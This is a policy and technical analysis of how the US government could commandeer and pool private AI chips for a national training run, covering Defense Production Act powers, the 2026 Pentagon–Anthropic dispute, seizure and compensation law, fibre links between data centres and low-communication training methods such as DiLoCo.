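The government could also use the DPA to buy its own chips. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed this as a way to start a state-owned cloud service for research and public projects. The aim was to reduce dependence on the few companies that dominate the cloud business, not to train one large model, but chips bought this way could also be used for a national AI project.

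Title III lets the president buy an "industrial resource or a critical technology item" for the government's use. Dodge argues that GPUs qualify because military AI depends on them. In 2003 Congress also added the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems, to the act's definition of national defence. The president would have to find that GPUs are essential to defence, that the market would not supply enough of them without government action, and that buying them is the most practical and cost-effective solution. Purchases above $50 million also need an act of Congress. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency or to prevent a shortage that would severely impair defence, and presidents often do. Trump used the waiver in each of a series of energy decisions in April 2026. The House bill would abolish the waiver, but it would also drop the need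 for an act of Congress.

Dodge would then use Title I to make chipmakers fill the government's order before those of other customers. The Biden administration used the same power in 2022 during the baby formula shortage. This is the most useful part of the proposal for a government in a hurry, because it would divert new chips before anyone depended on them.

The legal argument is fairly strong, but the available funding is small. The act has its own fund, for which Congress appropriated $588 million in the 2024 financial year. At Berg and Ho's price of about $45,000 per H100, that would buy 13,000 chips, or about one for every 2,000 now running in the country, with nothing left for buildings or power. Congress has since added $1 billion, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that up to $425 million of it is going to coal-fired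 power plants, $42 million to a gas pipeline and further sums to power lines and a coal export terminal.

The Pentagon has asked for far more, about $30.4 billion for the 2027 financial year. At Berg and Ho's price, that would buy roughly 680,000 H100e, somewhat less than Microsoft has at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. But the request is mainly for chemicals, minerals and munitions. The government would need a new appropriation from Congress to buy enough chips for the largest cluster in the country, and it would still have to wait for someone to build the data centre.

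### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic's contract prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to these terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new terms by that Friday or face an order under the DPA.

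Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought the government's chances depended on what it demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chose. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. According to Baker, some agencies believe they can make companies supply products they don't ordinarily make, but the act does not clearly give them that power. The Supreme Court had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, relying on the principle that a claim to vast powers needs clear support in the statute. Rozenshtein thought that neither side was certain to win, and that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured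 the government.

The government might instead want Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions. That looks much more like a new product. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though the government relied on a weaker law in that case. Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. Whether training a model counts as protected speech is unsettled.

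The courts never decided these points, because the litigation that followed was about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the threat to designate the company was hard to reconcile with the threat of an order under the DPA, which would treat its technology as essential to defence.

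A demand for computing would differ from the demand on Anthropic in ways that help both the government and the companies. It would help the government that cloud companies rent out chips every day, so they would struggle to argue that computing capacity is a new product. It would help the companies that an order for most of a company's chips would cut off nearly all its other customers, whereas Anthropic could have given the government access to a finished model without cutting off its own. The order would also have to go to the chips' owner, since an order to Anthropic could at most redirect the capacity it rents.

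The government might not need a formal order. Baker observes that a company can be moved to cooperate merely because a power exists. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic did not give way, and the dispute was still in court nine months later. A government that wanted to start a training run within weeks could not count on persuading every company it needed.

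### Older powers to seize plants and networks

Some older statutes allow the government to take over private facilities. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, better known as the conscription law, lets the president order goods from any plant, mine or other facility that can produce them, provided Congress has authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president can take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it. This power does not require a state of war.

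A separate military procurement law lets the president place compulsory orders "in time of war or when war is imminent", and seize plants whose owners refuse. It covers plants that make arms or other necessary supplies for the armed forces, or that the government could easily convert to make them.

Both laws are a poor fit for data centres. They refer to articles, materials and products, and a court would have to decide whether a trained model is one of those or whether the data centre only provides a service. They also allow seizure only as a penalty for refusing a government order, so a company that accepted the order would keep control of its chips even if the government preferred to run them itself. The threat of seizure would give most companies a strong reason to cooperate.

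These laws would also be useful if the DPA lapsed, as it did from October 1990 to August 1991, when the United States was preparing for and fighting the Gulf War. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that used the selective service and procurement laws to keep priority orders going.

The Communications Act of 1934 could make it easier for a wartime government to take the cables between the chips than the chips themselves. Once the president has proclaimed a war or the threat of one, section 706 allows the government to use or control any facility for wire communication and its equipment, but the government must compensate the owners. Congress wrote the section with telephone and telegraph companies in mind. It would probably cover fibre-optic cables between cities, but it is much less clear that a building full of GPUs is a communications facility just because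 it is connected to the internet.

### What a court would block and what it would price

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman faced a strike that threatened to stop steel production. He ordered the Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. The Court held, in an opinion by Justice Black, that a president's power to seize property has to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman the power to seize the mills.

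Title II of the DPA was still in force when Truman seized the steel mills. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either that title or the selective service law, and called the procedure under Title II "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman lost even though Congress had given him a power to requisition property, which he had chosen not to use. A president who wanted to take chips on his own authority today would have less statutory power than Truman had, because Congress let that power expire. He could argue that AI was a graver emergency than a steel strike, but the Court did not accept the needs of an actual war as a substitute for a statute.

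The ruling came 55 days after the seizure. Three weeks after the seizure, a district judge had ordered the government to return the mills, but higher courts suspended that order during the appeal, so the government held the mills for most of the 55 days. A chip seizure of the same length would cover more than half of a 100-day training run. The government could copy the partly trained model before returning the machines, so a court that wanted to prevent this would have to act much sooner.

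If Congress passed a new requisition law, which it could do quickly in a war, the objection in *Youngstown* would no longer apply. The owners could argue about the price but would be unlikely to get the chips back, because courts do not normally block a taking that Congress has authorized if the owner can sue for compensation.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court considered how much the government owes for a temporary taking. The Army had taken over a family laundry in Omaha in 1942 and used it until 1946. The company had no other plant, so it had to stop serving its customers. The Court held that the government owed the company the plant's market rent and compensation for any loss in the value of its "trade routes", meaning its established list of customers. The government had in effect taken these too, by preventing the company from using them.

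A cloud company would have a similar claim for customers who moved to a competitor during the 100 days and never came back. If the government took every company's chips at once, however, those customers would have no competitor to move to and might well return. The rent would be easier to establish. SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic, for example, implies a rent of as much as $4.1 billion for 100 days. At an illustrative $2 an hour each, renting all of the roughly 28 million H100e that may now be running in the country would cost $134 billion over the same period. This is more than half of the annual budget in Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project, and the government would have to return the chips at the end.

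The cost of compensating the chips' owners might deter Congress, but it need not delay the training run, because the amount could be settled after the government takes the chips. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the laundry's owners were still arguing over their compensation in the Supreme Court three years after the Army had left.

### The people who run the clusters

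None of these powers would let the government make engineers work on the project. Title I of the DPA excludes "contracts of employment" from priority orders, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forcing people to stay in a job. Congress could renew the authority to conscript, which lapsed in 1973, and draft engineers into the military. They would have to turn up for work, but it would be hard to tell whether they were doing it well. The DPA's provision for outside experts, the National Defense Executive Reserve, relies on volunteers.

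A skeleton staff might keep an established cluster running. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, but software dealt with nearly all of them and only three required significant work by hand. To pool the chips, however, engineers would have to move a training program onto unfamiliar hardware, connect sites that had never operated together and find out why the result was slower than expected. The engineers who built the clusters are best able to do this, and they could do serious damage just by working slowly. A badly chosen setting can waste weeks of computing, and nobody could easily prove that an engineer had chosen it on purpose.

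In the supply-chain case, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Engineers working against their will inside a national project would pose the same risk and have better access.

Most of the companies' staff would probably do the work if offered a contract. When Truman seized the steel mills, he left the companies' presidents in place as managers, and the steelworkers stayed at work. The government also has some expertise of its own, since it employs people who run supercomputers with tens of thousands of AI chips at its national laboratories. Protests at technology companies have involved many more signatures than resignations. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, but only about a dozen are known to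 have resigned over it. The protest worked by persuading Google's management not to renew the contract, which would be much harder if the management were under a government order.

Staff at AI developers have sometimes been more united. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they were defending their chief executive rather than refusing to do a kind of work. If the government controlled all the large clusters, engineers who left would have few other places to do the same job.

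The reply is probably right about the people needed to keep data centres running, but this is less certain for the much smaller number who know how to train the largest models. Many in this smaller group are rich enough to stop working, and some joined their companies because of their views about how AI should develop. This is another reason for the government to prefer priority orders to seizure. Under an order, the engineers would keep their employer, shares and colleagues, and many would notice little change except that their company had a new customer.

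This arrangement would be harder to combine with secrecy. Many leading researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and the government does not normally give security clearances to non-citizens. A classified project would have to make exceptions for these researchers or do without them, even if they were willing to take part.

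## Linking distant data centres with dedicated fibre

Even if a government had secured both the chips and the engineers, the chips would still be spread across dozens of sites. To train one model on all of them, it would need links fast enough for replicas of the model at different sites to synchronize after every batch. Epoch AI published a detailed design for such a network to examine whether a company could run 10 GW of AI chips as one cluster without finding that much electricity in one place. Most of the arithmetic also applies to a government joining existing sites.

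The design places new data centres next to 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre ring connects the sites, which spread from Illinois to Philadelphia and south to Georgia. They have room for about 51,000 of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. That is about 9.3 million H100e, a third of what may now be running in the country. In 100 days at 30 per cent utilization, these chips could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

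### How long each update takes

Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters. The model has a common sparse design, in which each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only some of the parameters, in this case 4 trillion. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter that the token passes through, so the chips could process about 2,000 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^15) ≈ 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

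The parameters change once per batch, and Epoch AI sets the batch at 1.1 billion tokens. This gives the number of updates, and the time for each one in a run of 100 days:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates

8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

The design depends heavily on batch size. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the run would need 32 million updates, or one every 0.27 seconds. Synchronizing the sites takes about 0.22 seconds in Epoch AI's design, so it could lengthen such a run by 80 per cent.

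### Critical batch size

Larger batches help only up to the critical batch size, because beyond it a batch already gives an accurate enough estimate of which way the parameters should move. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured this effect by training hundreds of small language models with different settings. Their results roughly fit a formula based on earlier research:

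data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

The critical batch size is the size at which a model needs twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given quality. At that size it also needs twice the minimum number of updates. The formula implies this trade-off:

| Batch, as a multiple of the critical size | Data needed (minimum = 1) | Updates needed (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
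| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

If a project already trains at the critical batch size and the government doubles its chips, the project can double its batch without slowing each update. The number of updates then falls from twice the minimum to 1.5 times the minimum, so the run takes three quarters of the time but uses 50 per cent more computing to produce the same model. At ten times the critical batch size, doubling the chips would shorten the run by less than 5 per cent, even over perfect links.

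Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, so larger runs can use more chips. Another team found almost the same relationship with a different training method. Epoch AI extrapolated the relationship to 2,000 trillion tokens to get its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. This is a long extrapolation from experiments on models with at most a few billion parameters, but the design can tolerate a fairly large error. If the true critical size were half as large, each update would take 2.4 seconds, and synchronization would add about 9 per cent to the length of the run instead of 5.

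Training at the critical batch size also wastes computing. A slower run with small batches could reach the same quality with about half the data, so about half of the 5 × 10^28 FLOP shortens the run rather than improving the model. A single 10 GW site would have a similar problem, because it would also have to divide each batch among 3.7 million GPUs, leaving only about 300 tokens for each.

### Synchronizing in a quarter of a second

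Epoch AI allows synchronization to take 5 per cent as long as the arithmetic, or about 250 milliseconds per update. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, this would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The sites could reduce the delay by starting to send the adjustments for some layers while the chips were still working on others.

The sites synchronize by passing their adjustments around the ring in both directions. The software cuts the full set of adjustments into 23 chunks. Each chunk travels from site to site, and every site adds its own values to it. Once a chunk includes the values from all 23 sites, it continues around the ring until every site has the total. Each link carries about one full set of adjustments in each direction, and this amount hardly changes if more sites join.

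At 16 bits per parameter, a full set for the 72-trillion-parameter model is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Epoch AI gives each pair of neighbouring sites a connection of 6 petabits per second, so sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds. Light takes another 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through glass, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond. The total of about 220 milliseconds is within the limit.

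The connection would have 30 times the total capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic that can carry 200 terabits per second. Much of the traffic comes from using a sparse model, because the sites have to exchange adjustments for all 72 trillion parameters although each token uses only 4 trillion. A model with 4 trillion parameters, all of them active, would take as much computing to train on the same data but need only an eighteenth of the bandwidth. It would probably perform worse, but a government with poor links might accept that.

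Latency matters much less than bandwidth here. If each update takes 4.8 seconds, a 43-millisecond round trip between the American coasts adds less than 1 per cent. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) nevertheless expected latency to be the main limit in the long term, and thought this delay would be hard to overcome for ordinary synchronized training.

This works only because data parallelism needs one exchange per update. Epoch AI calculates that if engineers instead split each layer of the model between sites, a model with 120 layers would need 480 exchanges per update, one after another. Over 1,000 km, at 5 milliseconds each, these would add 2.4 seconds to every update.

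### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million. About $290 million is for the fibre, at roughly $53,000 per kilometre to bury the cable and $6,700 per kilometre for the cable itself. One pair of fibres can carry 64 signals of 800 gigabits per second on different wavelengths of light, or 51.2 terabits per second in total, so each connection needs about 120 pairs. The remaining $120 million pays for 240 switches at each site. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion and filling them with GB200 racks about $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of construction.

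Epoch AI's cost estimate for the network is probably too low because it leaves out the transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, a connection of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 at each end, and the whole ring needs 345,000. At an illustrative price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's total for the network.

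Epoch AI also excludes the amplifiers that strengthen the light along the way, because it puts them at only $500 to $1,000 per kilometre. But each fibre needs its own amplifier every 60 to 100 km, so with 240 fibres that budget would allow only a few hundred dollars per amplifier. The figure makes more sense as the price for a single pair of fibres, in which case the amplifiers would add roughly $300 million to $600 million. The network would then cost about $2.5 billion, nearly 3 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. This is still a small price for making 23 sites work as one, so a government is more likely to run short of time or equipment than of money for the network.

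### Runs that companies have already split between sites

Google has trained its largest models across several data centres since the first version of Gemini. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first version, describes the same approach as Epoch AI's design. Google split the model among the TPUs within each closely connected group and used data parallelism between groups. It later trained Gemini 2.5 in the same way on groups of 8,960 TPUs.

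In runs this large, hardware fails several times an hour, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When some of the chips failed, Google's software continued training on the rest at about 97 per cent of normal speed. Each failure interrupted training for tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more under the older method of waiting for replacements. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that 93 per cent of the run's time went into useful progress, compared with 97 per cent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. A national pool would need similar software at every site, because without it a failure in one company's data centre could stop training at all the others.

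Google's data centres may have been close together. Epoch AI estimates that the Gemini 2.5 run used 2 to 20 of these groups and suspects they were in two to four neighbouring buildings.

A test by Nvidia is better evidence about long distances. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept over 96 per cent of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 per cent. The software added up the adjustments to the model within each site before sending them over the long link, and it sent them in chunks while the chips kept computing.

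Signals took 21 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to Ashburn and back, about twice as long as light needs to travel through 2,000 km of glass. Real cables rarely run straight, and the equipment along them adds delay. If these factors also doubled the latency of Epoch AI's ring, it would rise from 24 to about 50 milliseconds, and synchronization would take about 240 milliseconds, just inside the limit.

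Nvidia's test isolates the effect of distance well, because both runs used the same number of GPUs in Oracle's cloud. But Epoch AI's design has about 1,200 times as many GPUs, and Nvidia has an interest in the result because it sells the chips and network equipment for such runs.

OpenAI split the training of GPT-4.5 because the necessary computing "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian (Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*).

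Microsoft is building something closer to Epoch AI's design. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 1,100 km apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Dedicated fibre connects them to each other and to older AI supercomputers. Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 speech that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second (quoted in Lockwood, *multicluster training*). Microsoft's announcement, *Infinite scale* (2025), explains the network's purpose but gives no measured speed for a training run across both sites.

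Smaller customers can now buy a similar service. In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFiber began offering two existing data centres, 83 km apart, as a single cluster. It connected them with 12 strands of dark fibre, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Dark fibre is cable already in the ground with no equipment sending light through it, so a customer can attach its own. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the link's bandwidth as 136 terabits per second. A year earlier, *GeoPipe* (2025) had called dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centres impractical and tested a link of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 km.

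The following table shows how long it takes to send one full set of adjustments over links of different speeds, at 16 bits per parameter. The times exclude latency and the extra data that network protocols add.

| Bandwidth | 1 trillion parameters | 72 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 s | 48 min |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 s | 1.9 min |
| 136 terabits per second (WhiteFiber) | 0.12 s | 8.5 s |
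| 400 terabits per second (Microsoft) | 0.04 s | 2.9 s |
| 1 petabit per second | 0.016 s | 1.2 s |
| 6 petabits per second (Epoch AI's design) | 0.003 s | 0.19 s |

If each update of a trillion-parameter model took 10 seconds of arithmetic, the 5 per cent limit would allow half a second for synchronization. This would require 32 terabits per second, less than a quarter of what WhiteFiber's link provides. But for Epoch AI's model, synchronization would take about 60 per cent as long as the arithmetic, even at Microsoft's 400 terabits per second.

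In all of these examples, one operator ran the machines at every site, and the chips were compatible. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, from October 2026, describes an exception, an experiment that joined three dissimilar supercomputers. However, the experiment used a small model and a method that synchronizes rarely, and the result was worse than training at one site.

### Joining sites that already exist

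A government that pooled existing chips would have to use the sites where companies have already installed them. The five largest are in Memphis, Abilene, New Carlisle, Atlanta and Pryor. A ring of straight lines linking all five would be about 4,000 km long, so latency would be no worse than in Epoch AI's design. Together the sites have the equivalent of about 4.35 million H100s. In 100 days at 8-bit speed and 30 per cent utilization, they could complete a run of 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, almost four times what Colossus 2 in Memphis could do alone.

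The bandwidth such a ring would need depends on the size of the training run. Suppose a project used four times as much computing to train a model twice as large on twice as much data. The critical batch size would grow only about 1.4-fold, so the project would have to fit about 1.4 times as many updates into the same 100 days. Each synchronization would have to move twice as much data in about 70 per cent of the time, which takes nearly three times the bandwidth. Scaling Epoch AI's design down in the same way gives about 3 petabits per second for the five-site ring, more than seven times what Microsoft has announced for its network.

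At 51.2 terabits per second per pair, each connection would need about 60 fibre pairs. The equipment would also be more complicated than in Epoch AI's design, where neighbouring sites are about 200 km apart on average. Patel and colleagues describe transceivers that plug straight into a data centre's switches and reach 120 to 500 km. The links in the five-site ring would be about 550 to 950 km long, so they would need either the more expensive equipment that telephone companies use on long routes or stations along the way that receive and resend the signal.

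Each site would also need enough spare ports. In Epoch AI's design, the smallest site has 1,530 racks, whose network ports can together carry 44 petabits per second. Connections to two neighbouring sites would use 12 petabits per second of that capacity, and the site's internal network would use the rest. At a site already running, engineers have usually assigned the ports to other work. They would have to add switches, and find space and power for them, or rewire the cluster while its customers waited.

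Small sites would add very little to a single run. Every site has to send and receive a full set of adjustments, however few chips it has. A site with 10,000 GPUs, each with a 400-gigabit port, could move only 4 petabits per second, too little for even one connection in Epoch AI's ring. A government would do better to give such sites separate work, such as running experiments or serving users.

Differences in size between the large sites would matter less. If one site has 100,000 GPUs and another 75,000, Patel and colleagues suggest giving the second site 75 per cent as much of each batch as the first, so that both finish at the same time. Unexpected delays are harder to manage. A single chip that runs 10 per cent slower than the rest can slow the whole run by 10 per cent. When several chips ran slowly during a run at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, utilization gradually fell from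 40 to 30 per cent before engineers found and removed them. In a pool of rival companies' sites, engineers looking for a slow chip would need access to every owner's systems.

The different types of chips would be an even bigger problem. New Carlisle has Amazon's Trainium chips, and Google's site in Pryor probably uses mostly TPUs. In principle, a site can use any chip as long as it sends its adjustments in the agreed format. Nvidia says that data parallelism hides differences in hardware between sites, and Microsoft's network connects several generations of Nvidia chips. But engineers would have to write separate versions of the training program for Nvidia chips, Trainium and TPUs, and make sure that all three produced nearly the same results. A mistake in one version could damage every site's copy of the model, because each site applies the combined adjustments.

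If the government left out New Carlisle and Pryor for this reason, the other three sites would have about 2.9 million H100e, and the gain over Colossus 2 alone would fall from almost fourfold to 2.6-fold. Connecting just Colossus 2 and Abilene would nearly double the available computing power with a single link about 950 km long, so a government in a hurry would probably start there.

### How fast companies build such links

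A five-site ring with 60 pairs of fibres would need about 300,000 fibre miles of cable, counting each strand separately. Compute Law Blog's *Long haul and middle mile fiber for AI data centers* cites an S&P Global figure of 159 million fibre miles of long-distance cable already in the United States, so the ring would need about 0.2% of that amount. Many of the existing strands are probably unused. Digging trenches and getting permission cost much more than the fibre itself, so companies usually install far more strands than they need at first. Patel and colleagues found that most American cities still had plenty of unused fibre in 2024.

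The difficulty would be finding 120 free strands along every part of the ring and out to the data centres. Bill Long, an executive at the fibre company Zayo, told RCR Wireless that a standard order used to be 8 to 12 fibres, but customers had started ordering 144 or even 432. Other buyers want the same unused cable. In July 2026 Google agreed to a deal worth over $1 billion for Verizon's dark fibre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*.

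Microsoft's experience suggests that a rich company can assemble a network quickly when much of the cable already exists. It added more than 120,000 fibre miles in a year. The company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that some of the cables were new, and that it had bought others years earlier and converted them. The five-site ring would need two and a half times as many fibre miles as Microsoft added that year. A government that could take over existing strands might manage this within a year, but it would also have to obtain transceivers and amplifiers for them. The fibre company Lightpath warns that fibre and equipment together can take up more than a year of a construction schedule.

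New routes take longer. In 2026 Zayo announced that it was building 8,000 miles of long-distance routes for an AI company, which Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster’ customer* identifies as Nvidia. By then Zayo had been planning the routes for more than two years. Over 5,000 of those miles follow routes Zayo already uses, and 3,000 are entirely new.

Some of the delay comes from landowners and contractors. Zayo's *You think building long haul fiber is easy* describes one of the company's projects on which a railway company raised its land-use fee tenfold during construction, and another on which a contractor's bankruptcy led to legal disputes that stopped work for months. Permits can also take a long time. On federal land, agencies have up to 270 days to decide on an application, according to Compute Law Blog.

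A government could speed up parts of this work by having its equipment orders filled first, hurrying its own agencies' permits and paying for routes that companies consider unprofitable. Chris Stansbury, the finance chief of the fibre company Lumen, told Fierce Network that "the economics stink" for building new routes and that Lumen had turned down several such deals. However much the government spent, it would still have to wait for crews to dig hundreds of kilometres of trenches and test the cable.

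Private companies may do much of this work before any government asks for it. Zayo's project for Nvidia includes more than 15 million fibre miles, about 50 times what the five-site ring would need. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* links the project to Nvidia's new equipment that lets distant data centres work together. If these routes pass near the largest sites, a government could take over capacity on them and build only the last few kilometres itself.

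## Training methods that need little communication between sites

A government that could not wait for new fibre could change the training method instead. In the fibre-linked runs, the sites combined their adjustments after every batch. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the sites exchange anything. This reduces the traffic so much that existing links between many data centres could carry it. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so a pool with many copies gets less out of each chip.

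### How DiLoCo works

At the start of each round, every site has the same parameters, written θ. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, after which site i has slightly different parameters, θᵢ. It calculates the difference and sends it to the other sites:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The sites average these changes over all n replicas:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) ÷ n

An optimizer is a rule for turning such information into new parameters. The sites use an ordinary one for their own steps, and DiLoCo adds an outer optimizer that updates the shared model once per round:

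v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9v)

Here v is a running total in which older rounds count for less. If several rounds push a parameter in the same direction, v builds up and moves that parameter further. Every site then replaces its parameters with the new θ and starts the next round. Without the running total, and with a step size of 1 instead of 0.7, θ would become the average of the sites' models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that outer optimizers without this kind of running total performed poorly.

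DiLoCo's main experiment used a language model with 150 million parameters and eight replicas that synchronized every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same number of steps and the same amount of computing. Using that computing for eight times as many small steps, one after another, lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long.

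The method also tolerated infrequent and unreliable communication. Perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher when the replicas synchronized every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50, and it rose by 2.1 per cent when each replica randomly missed half of the exchanges. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

### How much traffic it saves

Take a model with a trillion parameters whose chips need 10 seconds for each step. With ordinary data parallelism and 16-bit adjustments, each link in a ring of sites carries an average of:

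10^12 × 16 bits ÷ 10 s = 1.6 terabits per second

If the sites synchronize every 100 steps and send 4-bit updates, the average is:

10^12 × 4 bits ÷ (100 × 10 s) = 4 gigabits per second

This is a 400-fold saving, 100-fold from communicating less often and fourfold from sending smaller numbers.

Plain DiLoCo needs faster links than this average suggests, because the sites send the whole update at once while their chips wait. To keep the wait to 50 seconds per round, or 5 per cent of the training time, a link would have to carry 80 gigabits per second. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95 per cent of the time while training Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit updates. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34. The reduction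 was only about tenfold because ordinary training can send most of its adjustments while the chips are working.

A follow-up by Google researchers, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), gives DiLoCo the same advantage. The software divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different steps, which spreads the traffic over the whole round. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit, so the new values arrive a few steps out of date. This does little harm if the delay is short. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of about five steps. Its own method lets an exchange last a whole round and, in tests on models of up to 500 million parameters, did better than earlier methods that tried this. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead accepts approximate agreement between the replicas, which shortens the wait and makes the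 run less sensitive to failed connections.

With these savings, existing cables would be enough for a large pool. For synchronous training, the ring joining the five largest American sites would need about 3 petabits per second if the chips spent no more than 5 per cent of their time waiting for exchanges. Synchronizing every 100 steps with 4-bit updates would cut the traffic 400-fold, and spreading it over the whole round would reduce the necessary speed another 20-fold. The ring would then need roughly 400 gigabits per second, which one 800-gigabit signal on a single pair of fibres could carry. The synchronous design would need about 60 pairs on every connection. Microsoft has announced capacity for its own network that is about a thousand times what the ring would need.

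### How far updates can shrink

Four bits per value seems to be close to the limit for simple rounding. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compared updates with different numbers of bits per value on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 0.09 per cent. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32 per cent, and at 1 bit by 83 per cent.

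Sites can also send only part of each update, such as the quarter of the values that changed most. They usually store the rest and add it to later updates, so that small changes are eventually sent too. Epoch AI estimates that combining this method with 4-bit values would allow the same connections to support a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion parameters and used 8-bit updates.

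Companies normally design long-distance optical links to deliver data without errors 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, November 2026) simulated DiLoCo training between four sites to test whether it needs links this reliable. On a small task, 5 bits per value kept the increase in final error below 1 per cent, and each site could miss about 2 per cent of the rounds, equivalent to two days of broken connections in a 100-day run.

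Relaxing the reliability standard gains little. At 1,000 km, sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a link could carry, but accepting more downtime added only another 6 per cent. Some bits also had to arrive intact. Each block of 32 values shares a scale, a number that sets the size of all of them, and a single wrong scale can change the model enormously. In a test with a small language model, an error rate of one in a million in these scales ruined the run.

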